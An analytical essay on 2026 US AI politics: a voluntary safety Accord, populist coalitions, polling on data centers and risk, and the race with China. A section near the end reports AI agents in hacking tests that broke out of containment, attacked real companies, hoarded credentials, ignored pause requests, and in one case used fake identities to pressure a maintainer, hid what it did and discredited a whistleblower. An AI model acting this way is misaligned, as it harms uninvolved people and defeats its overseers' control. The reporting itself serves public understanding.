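According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report shows why the second and fourth layers might be the hardest to get right. An internal team can find a problem and still fail to change anything, so it matters whether the board committee is independent of the chief executive.

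Amodei, who signed the Accord, called it "a start". Sacks, who did not sign it, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" and credited Trump's leadership. The Accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and the White House was considering whether to turn the promises into either.

At first the Accord had no dates. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, adopted a charter in October. On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting, in the words of the White House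 statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These dates make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask a company on January 1 whether it has hired an auditor. But the Accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still learn nothing about its models for a year.

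On the same day as the Accord, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, and asked Congress to write the new name into law. The order requires nothing of companies and, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter, leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged. It may still confuse the debate, because Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence, and the administration now uses nearly the same term for all AI, including spam filters.

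### The cryptography request

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

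After the December 3 meeting, the White House said publicly that, in the government's assessment, the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This is compatible with the reported request, since a discovery that is harmless today could still lead to a harmful attack. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

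If the report is accurate, part of the administration has asked two companies to stop a particular line of AI research because the results might be dangerous. It made the request privately and without published criteria, so outsiders have no good way to judge whether the request was justified or whether the companies are following it. The request does not mean that the NSA shares Amodei's fears, since intelligence agencies have always worried about who can break codes, whether or not a machine is involved.

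### What happens to a company that refuses

None of these measures carries a stated penalty for a company that refuses to take part or breaks a promise:

| Measure | What it asks of companies | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | Optional access for the government, for up to 30 days | None |
| September 29 Accord | Four layers of controls and audits | None |
| Renaming order | Nothing; it applies to federal agencies | None |
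| December 3 timetable | Team, auditor and plan by December 31; internal standards by January 31 | None |
| NSA request, as reported | Pause cryptography research; limit further work to a small team | None reported |

Safety advocates object that a morally binding promise is not enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Sanders and Casar had already accused three of the six signers of breaking earlier safety promises. By contrast, a large developer that skipped its yearly audit could face daily fines under the FRONTIER Act.

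The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes nearly the opposite complaint about the government's reviews. It argues that the administration punished Anthropic with export controls, and that this implicitly threatens every other developer. It says a program is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that turn down its requests. It also calls the arrangement a licensing system, which the June order disclaims and Sacks reportedly feared.

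Both complaints can be true. A company that ignores the Accord breaks no law, but it may fear losing a contract or having its next model placed under export controls. It cannot know what penalty refusing would bring, or whether a rival on better terms with the president would face the same one. A statute with fixed fines and hearings would be formally stricter, but in some ways it would also protect companies better.

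The best defense of voluntary commitments is that they can be adopted quickly and changed easily, which matters in a field where a rule can go out of date within months. Trump and the companies signed the Accord seventeen days after Amodei's essay. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act on the same day, its main regulations would not have been due until late March 2027, almost three months after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors. If the four layers turn out to be the wrong ones, the task force can revise them at its next meeting, whereas amending the Act would again take 60 votes in the Senate.

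But companies can drop a promise as easily as they can revise it, and they are most likely to want to when keeping it becomes expensive. Speed is therefore a good reason to start with voluntary commitments, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. The Accord's reference to "laws or regulations" leaves room for Congress to follow the industry's rules with a statute, as Senator Tillis had suggested.

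### A change of view, or a preference for discretion?

Observers disagree about whether the June order broke with the administration's earlier policy. A legal analysis on Mondaq called it "a notable departure" for an administration that had consistently resisted anything that might impede AI. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* went further and called it "a full circle". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* described continuity, because the order kept the administration's preference for voluntary arrangements over mandates.

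Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as this administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. "Full circle" overstates the change, because Biden's order required companies to share their test results and Trump's does not. The Accord then went beyond hacking to cover biological and chemical risks, and models that get into systems they were never meant to reach. Trump has not withdrawn the word "hoax", but his administration now asks companies to guard against a smaller version of the loss of control that he ridicules.

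This may have more to do with voters than with a new assessment of the danger. AI had become a political liability for Republicans by September, and the Accord came five weeks before the midterms. The June order is harder to explain that way, because Trump signed it without an audience.

The administration's approach to compelling companies has been more consistent. Each of its steps on frontier safety has left officials free to decide, case by case, what to ask of a company and how much pressure to apply. The administration does not oppose all federal AI legislation. In March it published its own legislative framework, which followed a December 2025 order on state AI laws and a promise to keep any federal rules "minimally burdensome", according to EY.

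That preference describes Trump better than Sacks. Trump trusts a strong president with this power, while Sacks reportedly opposed even voluntary reviews because of what a later president might do with them. If the July text of the FRONTIER Act became law, a president could restrict a model as an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. This would take some freedom to act away from both Trump and the future administration that Sacks worries about.

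## Where the two populist camps agree and where they part

On most questions the two populist camps are closer to each other than to the administration, though the populist right is often divided:

| | Populist left | Populist right | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious is catastrophic risk? | Sanders fears extinction; some on the labor left call that hype | Bannon fears superintelligence; Hawley stressed jobs and children until the July breakout | Trump calls an AI takeover a hoax; his officials do prepare for hacking by AI |
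| Who is to blame? | The billionaires who own AI companies | Silicon Valley's elite and its transhumanists | "Doomers", advocacy groups and the media |
| What should government do? | Ban superintelligence, approve models before release, take half of each large AI company | Test models, protect children, make developers liable | Ask companies for voluntary reviews and promises |
| Who should govern? | Congress, through a new department | Hawley says Congress, DeSantis the states, Bannon the president | The president |
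| What about data centers? | A national moratorium | Hawley wants a national moratorium, DeSantis a local right to refuse | Build them fast, with companies paying for the power |

Bannon wants to work through the president, which is surprising in a movement that distrusts distant power. In May 2026 he was one of more than 60 Trump allies who asked the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release, Axios reported. They complained in their letter of "unelected elites" who "experiment on the public without safeguards", according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Two weeks later Trump signed his order, which made the reviews voluntary.

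Bannon therefore agrees with Sanders about what the government should do to AI companies, but with Trump about who in government should do it. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* draws the same contrast between Bannon and Casar, who would limit concentrated power by law and fund regulators to enforce the limits. Bannon himself gave a reason to doubt his plan when he told The New York Times in 2025 that the technology magnates around Trump were already "inside the wire". A president who listens to them may not regulate strictly.

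Thomas Massie of Kentucky, a Republican who is leaving the House, also looks to the executive branch to oversee AI. He thinks technology executives write the rules for their own industry and pay for politicians' campaigns. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). In a December 2025 Fox News poll, only 11 percent of voters wanted the president to oversee AI, while 28 percent chose the industry itself, 26 percent the states and 24 percent Congress.

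The two populist camps blame much the same people, while the administration mostly blames those who warn of danger. Sam Altman faces both kinds of criticism. Sanders counts him among the "AI oligarchs", according to Giella, and Altman had endorsed a slower pace because of the kind of danger that Trump dismissed as a hoax.

### A declaration and a conference

The camps have cooperated mainly through the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2025 superintelligence statement that Bannon signed. In January 2026 it gathered about 90 people at a New Orleans hotel for a secret meeting, and the guests did not know who else was coming. Church leaders and conservative academics met with union representatives, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026).

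In March the institute published the result, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It has 34 principles under five themes, including keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentration of power, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck were "fighting for the same thing".

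Principles are much easier to agree on than bills, which have to name an agency and specify who pays. Sanders could read the principle of "avoiding concentration of power" as a reason for the public to own half of OpenAI, while Hawley could read it as a reason for the government to own none.

The institute also hosted the Pro-Human Assembly, the September 15 conference in Washington where Sanders and Bannon both spoke. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, reported that Casar drew vigorous applause by proposing to ban "AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control". Sanders told AI executives to stop pouring money into super PACs, political groups that can raise unlimited funds. Alex Bores, who had championed AI regulation in New York's legislature, also spoke. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry, had spent roughly $8 million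 to defeat him in a congressional primary. Janssen saw real appetite for a fight with the companies but could not tell what action would follow. The House members who opened the event disagreed about how to regulate AI.

The letter to Senate leaders that the Institute for Family Studies signed, dated the next day, was more specific. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it called for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, and its signers included progressive groups such as Public Citizen and Common Cause. Both demands could be written into a bill. But the letter had few conservative signers. One was the Alliance for Secure AI, whose head, Brendan Steinhauser, had also signed the May letter to Trump. So far the link between the camps seems to depend on a small number of people.

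### The demand to see the White House framework

Left- and right-leaning groups jointly demanded that the White House publish its framework for reviewing new models, but the right-leaning signers were not populists. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) lists Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which both favor free markets, alongside Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, but neither Sanders nor Bannon signed it.

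The groups argued that early access to frontier models gives the government power to restrict what the public can use, and that the public should know how officials will use it. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. A libertarian worried about officials and a progressive worried about companies can both endorse these arguments, because neither has to say what the framework should contain. The White House had still not published the framework by October 6, and by then the pressure was coming from Democrats (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

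### Why they oppose data centers

The two camps come closest to wanting the same law on data centers. Trump firmly disagrees with both and has accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar (2026).

Opponents of local AI data centers have varied reasons. When Gallup asked them in April to explain why in their own words, half mentioned the centers' use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution. About one in five mentioned traffic, land use and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 78 percent of people who worry about the environment opposed a local center, against 52 percent of those who don't. The gap was much smaller between people who worry about the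 supply and price of energy and those who don't (73 against 65 percent).

Hawley and Sanders can both vote to stop data center construction, but they would soon disagree about when to let it start again. Suppose a company builds a gas-fired power plant next to its data center so that the neighbors' bills do not rise. That could satisfy the GRID Act, Hawley's February bill, under which companies would supply their own power. It would probably fail the test in Sanders's moratorium bill, which also forbids harm to the environment and requires union jobs.

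### What makes a joint law difficult

The two camps also disagree about safety testing. Sanders and Casar want a permanent department, while Hawley's testing program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. They are even further apart on public ownership. They disagree less about unions than one might expect, since Hawley has backed much of the Teamsters' agenda.

Other disagreements have little to do with AI but would affect any agency that regulates it:

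- Sanders has supported restrictions on AI-generated misinformation. Hawley spent years accusing technology companies of censoring conservatives, and would be wary of letting officials decide what counts as misinformation.
- Ocasio-Cortez objects to immigration agents' use of AI, while Bannon wants stricter immigration enforcement.
- Bannon wants Trump to have more power over AI companies. Few Democrats would vote for that.

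Both sides also hope to win elections with the issue, which gives each less reason to settle it with the other's help. Casar told Politico that he could "smell blood in the water", meaning that public anger over corporate price gouging gave Democrats an opening.

A narrower bill might avoid most of these disagreements, because banning a single practice doesn't require a new department or a position on whether AI could cause human extinction. One of Casar's bills, the Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act, would ban software that uses personal data to set different prices or wages for each person, according to Straight Arrow News. Hawley held a hearing on this kind of pricing in August. Casar says Delta Air Lines already prices tickets this way, but Delta denies using personal data.

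### Will the coalition last?

In spring 2026, the journalist Kai Williams argued in Understanding AI that AI's opponents were unlikely to form a broad and lasting coalition. They dislike the same industry, he wrote, but disagree about the threat and the remedy. Besides their dispute over whether extinction warnings are hype, he gave three practical reasons.

People who fight a data center may stop campaigning once they have won. In Howell Township, Michigan, more than a hundred residents spoke against a project at a meeting that ran past two in the morning, and the developer later withdrew. Nationally, local opposition helped to stop more than 25 projects in 2025. But developers can move, as one did when it gave up on Matthews, North Carolina, and proposed a similar project a hundred miles north. The factories that make servers for data centers meet almost no resistance.

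Safety advocates are few. The largest AI safety protest in American history, in San Francisco in March, drew about 200 people. Williams also noted that some safety advocates think the most common complaint about data centers, that they use too much water, is greatly exaggerated, which makes it awkward for them to march with people who oppose data centers.

The third reason is that unions have no single goal. They have won protections in contract fights, as Hollywood's actors and writers did in 2023, but those wins do not amount to a national demand. Williams acknowledged that Sanders's moratorium might unite these groups, since it would give residents a halt to construction and everyone else some leverage over Congress, but he thought the industry was more likely to keep growing.

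Events since then have gone against part of his argument. Conservatives and progressives have signed joint demands, the July breakout gave safety advocates an example that people outside the field could understand, and Hawley now wants a national moratorium too. Local activism also continued, and in November voters sided with restrictions on data centers in 46 of 47 local ballot measures, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026).

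His doubts about turning this into federal law have held up better, since the camps' main bills are still separate. The newest bipartisan group in the House, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, comes from the center. According to Newsweek, one of its founders, the California Democrat George Whitesides, complains that Washington too often frames the debate as a choice between doing nothing and banning AI. Casar and Sanders could not easily join him while keeping their ban.

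Bannon may also have less support on AI than his prominence suggests. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 57 percent of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement viewed AI favorably, compared with 53 percent of all Republicans. Among Democrats, 61 percent viewed it unfavorably. The poll predates the July breakout, so opinion may have changed since.

### What voters tell pollsters

Every recent poll on local data centers has found more opposition among Democrats than Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) also found that opposition had risen 12 points in four months. The July figures below are from a Politico poll covered in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026), and the August ones from a Heatmap poll that TechRadar reported:

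| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | What it asked about | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2–18 | US adults | An AI data center in their area | 71%; strongly opposed: Democrats 56%, independents 48%, Republicans 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in their area | 61%; Democrats 69%, Republicans 54%, independents 53% |
| Politico, published July 21 | 2024 voters | A data center within 3 miles of home | Harris voters 53%, Trump voters 33% |
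| Heatmap, mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | A facility near their community | 75%; opponents lead by 75 points among Democrats, 65 among independents, 43 among Republicans |
| NBC exit poll, November | Midterm voters | A new data center in their community | 76% |

Politico and Annenberg polled within weeks of each other and got very different results on the right. One reported on Trump voters and the other on Republicans, groups that don't fully overlap, but the question wording probably matters too. For instance, offering a neutral answer can change the result a lot. In Gallup's poll, 71 percent of respondents opposed a data center in their area, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant.

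*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll of American adults conducted in September, found that 74 percent thought it very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 17 percent thought it somewhat important. The poll also found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" was favored by 86 percent and opposed by 9 percent.

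Fewer people want a pause in AI development, as Sanders does, than a slowdown. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30 percent of respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. A September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

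Trump voters are less hostile to regulation than the president is. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, only 13 percent of them thought the federal government should stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Those are very different answers, and the second is close to what the White House later negotiated with the six companies.

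There is a similar gap over state laws. In a poll collected by Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, 43 percent of Trump voters opposed using a military spending bill to block state AI rules, while 25 percent supported it. Among Harris voters, 70 percent were opposed.

In the week of Trump's "hoax" posts, Politico ran an online poll on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Its pollster, Public First, questioned 2,064 adults, according to Express News (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown of the poll, which ran from September 13 to 15. In it, 17 percent thought this outcome almost certain, 46 percent saw a large or moderate risk, 15 percent a small one, and 7 percent none. Many headlines gave the total for the first two groups, 63 percent. That total includes people who see only a moderate risk, so it does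 not mean that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity.

### How much do voters care?

People can hold alarming opinions about AI without acting on them. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, a magazine, conducted between May 29 and June 3. Of those polled, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked other issues higher.

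The NBC exit poll in November seems to show the opposite, since 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, because the July breakout and a campaign full of arguments about AI came between the two polls. But the questions also differed. The Argument had people choose two issues, while NBC asked voters to rate a subject it had named, and a voter can call many subjects major. NBC's figure also combines AI with data centers and does not distinguish voters who wanted more regulation from those who wanted less.

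Support tends to shrink when a poll question includes a tradeoff. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent supported guardrails in general. In Politico's September poll, 43 percent would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37 percent would accept the risk to stay ahead. None of these questions covered what people would personally give up, such as a cheaper service or a job at a data center.

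It is also unclear which party would gain. In October, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Voters who want regulation but trust neither party to provide it may vote on the cost of living instead.

The ballot measures are better evidence of commitment, because people had to turn out and the results have consequences. Sanders called them "an unmistakable message" to Congress. But the votes took place where opponents were already organized enough to force them, so they probably overstate opposition elsewhere. They also concerned land, water and electricity, so a resident who voted to keep a data center off nearby farmland may have no opinion about superintelligence and may not object if the company builds in another state.

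## Whether the danger justifies slowing down while China competes

President Trump and Senator Sanders disagree on a question close to the one Politico asked in September, whether people would accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer. Trump calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax and thinks slowing down would give China the lead. Sanders would slow down anyway. In a post on X reported by Axios, he wrote that if the companies' own leaders admit they are losing control of a dangerous technology, it is "irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward". Steve Bannon and some others on the right also think the risk of disaster outweighs the drawbacks of delay.

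Some invented numbers show where they differ. Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 8 percent, but raise the chance of China taking the lead from 20 percent to 50 percent. The slowdown would then be worthwhile if a catastrophe were more than 15 times as bad as a Chinese lead. Anyone who takes "catastrophe" to mean human extinction will easily accept that ratio, while someone who thinks there is no danger will see no benefit in slowing down, whatever the ratio. A slowdown might also fail to reduce the danger if a less careful Chinese company took the lead.

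### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several of its models could hack, run with weaker safeguards than its customers get. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck, mostly on those 198, looked for answers elsewhere. They got onto the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took full control of one server, copied a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

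The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Most already had an answer that the test would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found the answer, so they kept going for days. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the break-ins "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorized code on a real company's system, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO".

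OpenAI could have caught this much earlier. In late May, staff noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how much the agents were communicating. The company connected its agents to the attack only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company also found that the instructions and controls in its public product can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure, which is reassuring about ordinary use. But OpenAI had the tools and had not applied them to this test, which makes David Sacks's view that companies can look after safety themselves harder to defend.

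### Anthropic's four cases and the British test

Nine days after OpenAI went public, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models, found among 141,006 test runs. In September it disclosed a fourth, which had happened in January. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A configuration error had connected the tests to the real internet, although the models had been told they had no access.

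The models did real harm. One, Opus 4.7, mistook a real company for its fictional target because the two had similar names, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic first suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation and now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two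 newer Claude models. In the four cases, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task.

Concealment did appear in a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

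In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned the maintainer. The agent then tried to hide what it had done and used a fake account to discredit Demir, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its security alert and found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

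The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and an error in some of the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, reports that when AISI's researchers replayed the scenario, the model often attacked even in situations where, asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The researchers got similar results with other companies' models. These results make it hard to dismiss the behavior as a model mistaking the scenario for a game.

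Newer models do not always behave better. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

### From breaking rules to taking over

In all these incidents, models went beyond their instructions and harmed, or tried to harm, people who had nothing to do with the tests. None of the incidents showed that the models could take over. To do that, AI systems would have to keep operating after people had noticed them, which would probably mean getting their own money and computers and withstanding organized efforts to shut them down. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number and failed. OpenAI's agents got in each other's way, and some ignored others' requests to pause. When OpenAI and AISI discovered what was happening, they could still stop the tests.

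In the Hugging Face attack, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This part of the attack resembles the early stages of the scenarios that worry Sanders. People who fear an AI takeover have long predicted that AI systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. The agents' conduct is some evidence for that tendency, but much weaker evidence that they could succeed against people trying to stop them.

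Fear of AI has also exceeded the evidence. Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The outages drew attention to AI, but the Associated Press reported that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organizations are hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found, and a rushed patch can break something else. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the National Security Agency's outage.

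### How quickly the models are improving

The case for slowing down depends less on July's models than on their successors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached up to 27 hours, from about an hour in March 2025. Another year at that rate would raise the figure tenfold, to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

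AI progress is weaker on tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The time horizons are rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the date of a milestone by only about four months either way, so it matters little to the debate if the trend continues.

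Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the models' time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the past growth was less impressive than it looked. But the leading models had passed that range by early 2025, so this does not explain away their progress since then.

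The companies' own records of everyday work pose a more serious challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these records with extrapolations from METR's chart. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations predict that models can complete tasks 33 times as long as they manage inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as they manage inside Google. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the share in March, but these tasks are still far shorter than 27 hours. Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on tidy tests that leave out the messiness of real work.

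METR has also examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a process Dario Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz, an alarmed commentator, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

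Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) treated the assessment as a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research soon, but only a moderate reason to expect runaway progress afterward. Experiments still require computing power, and a shortage of it could slow research even if AI did all the thinking.

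Experts' estimates of the danger and its timing vary widely. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a related milestone, when AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert chose 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) chose 2047. Trump could accurately cite this panel, as Sanders could Christiano, but the institute surveyed it in April and May, before the July breakout and METR's autumn findings. AI could also become dangerous before it outperforms professionals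 in every field, since the July agents needed only to be good at hacking.

### How far behind China is

The best measurements of China's lag are of hacking ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models anyone can download, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap between open and closed models was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A joint British and American evaluation also found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading American models. The gap may differ in other fields, or for Chinese models that their developers keep private.

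A lead of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies kept up their pace, the United States would probably lose its lead in hacking ability. One of Amodei's proposed waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would be shorter than the lead, but two could use up most or all of it. Audits and incident reports need not cause any delay, so competition with China is a much weaker argument against the FRONTIER Act than against Sanders's open-ended pause.

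But Chinese companies might not keep up their pace, because they depend heavily on American chips. Since November 19, the US has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers, including those in other countries, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times. The US government could therefore slow AI development in both countries at once, at least for a while.

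The Hugging Face attack complicates the idea that AI is a race between two countries. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model that it ran on its own computers. Models that anyone can download help both defenders and attackers. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. An American pause would not stop that, though it could delay later advances.

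### What Beijing has said and agreed to

Chinese officials do describe AI as a danger, but they do not always mean the danger Sanders has in mind. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI threatens China's national security and that foreign powers could use it to disrupt social order. RTL Today reported that Chen singled out the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model, and called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". Chen's remarks express more fear of American AI than of AI that nobody controls. That fear could lead Beijing to seek limits on both countries or to race harder.

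Trump has negotiated with China despite dismissing the risk of a takeover. After President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

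These talks produced no limit on training, no inspections and no shared definition of a dangerous model. The incident channel may be the most useful result, because a government that learns quickly about an accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack. Still, an American negotiator could test China's language about human control, which is weak evidence that Beijing would accept a slowdown and somewhat better evidence that it would discuss one.

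### The race argument, step by step

The argument against slowing down has four steps, and the administration accepts all of them:

| Step | Who rejects it, and why |
|---|---|
| The country that leads in AI gains a large and lasting advantage | Sanders, in the case of superintelligence, which he thinks would operate beyond human control |
| If the United States slowed down, China would take the lead | Supporters of short delays, because the United States is months ahead, and of chip controls, which would slow China too |
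| China would not agree to slow down as well | Sanders, who wants a worldwide ban; Amodei also hopes for an understanding with authoritarian governments |
| A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of continuing at full speed | Sanders and Bannon, who think the danger includes losing control of AI altogether |

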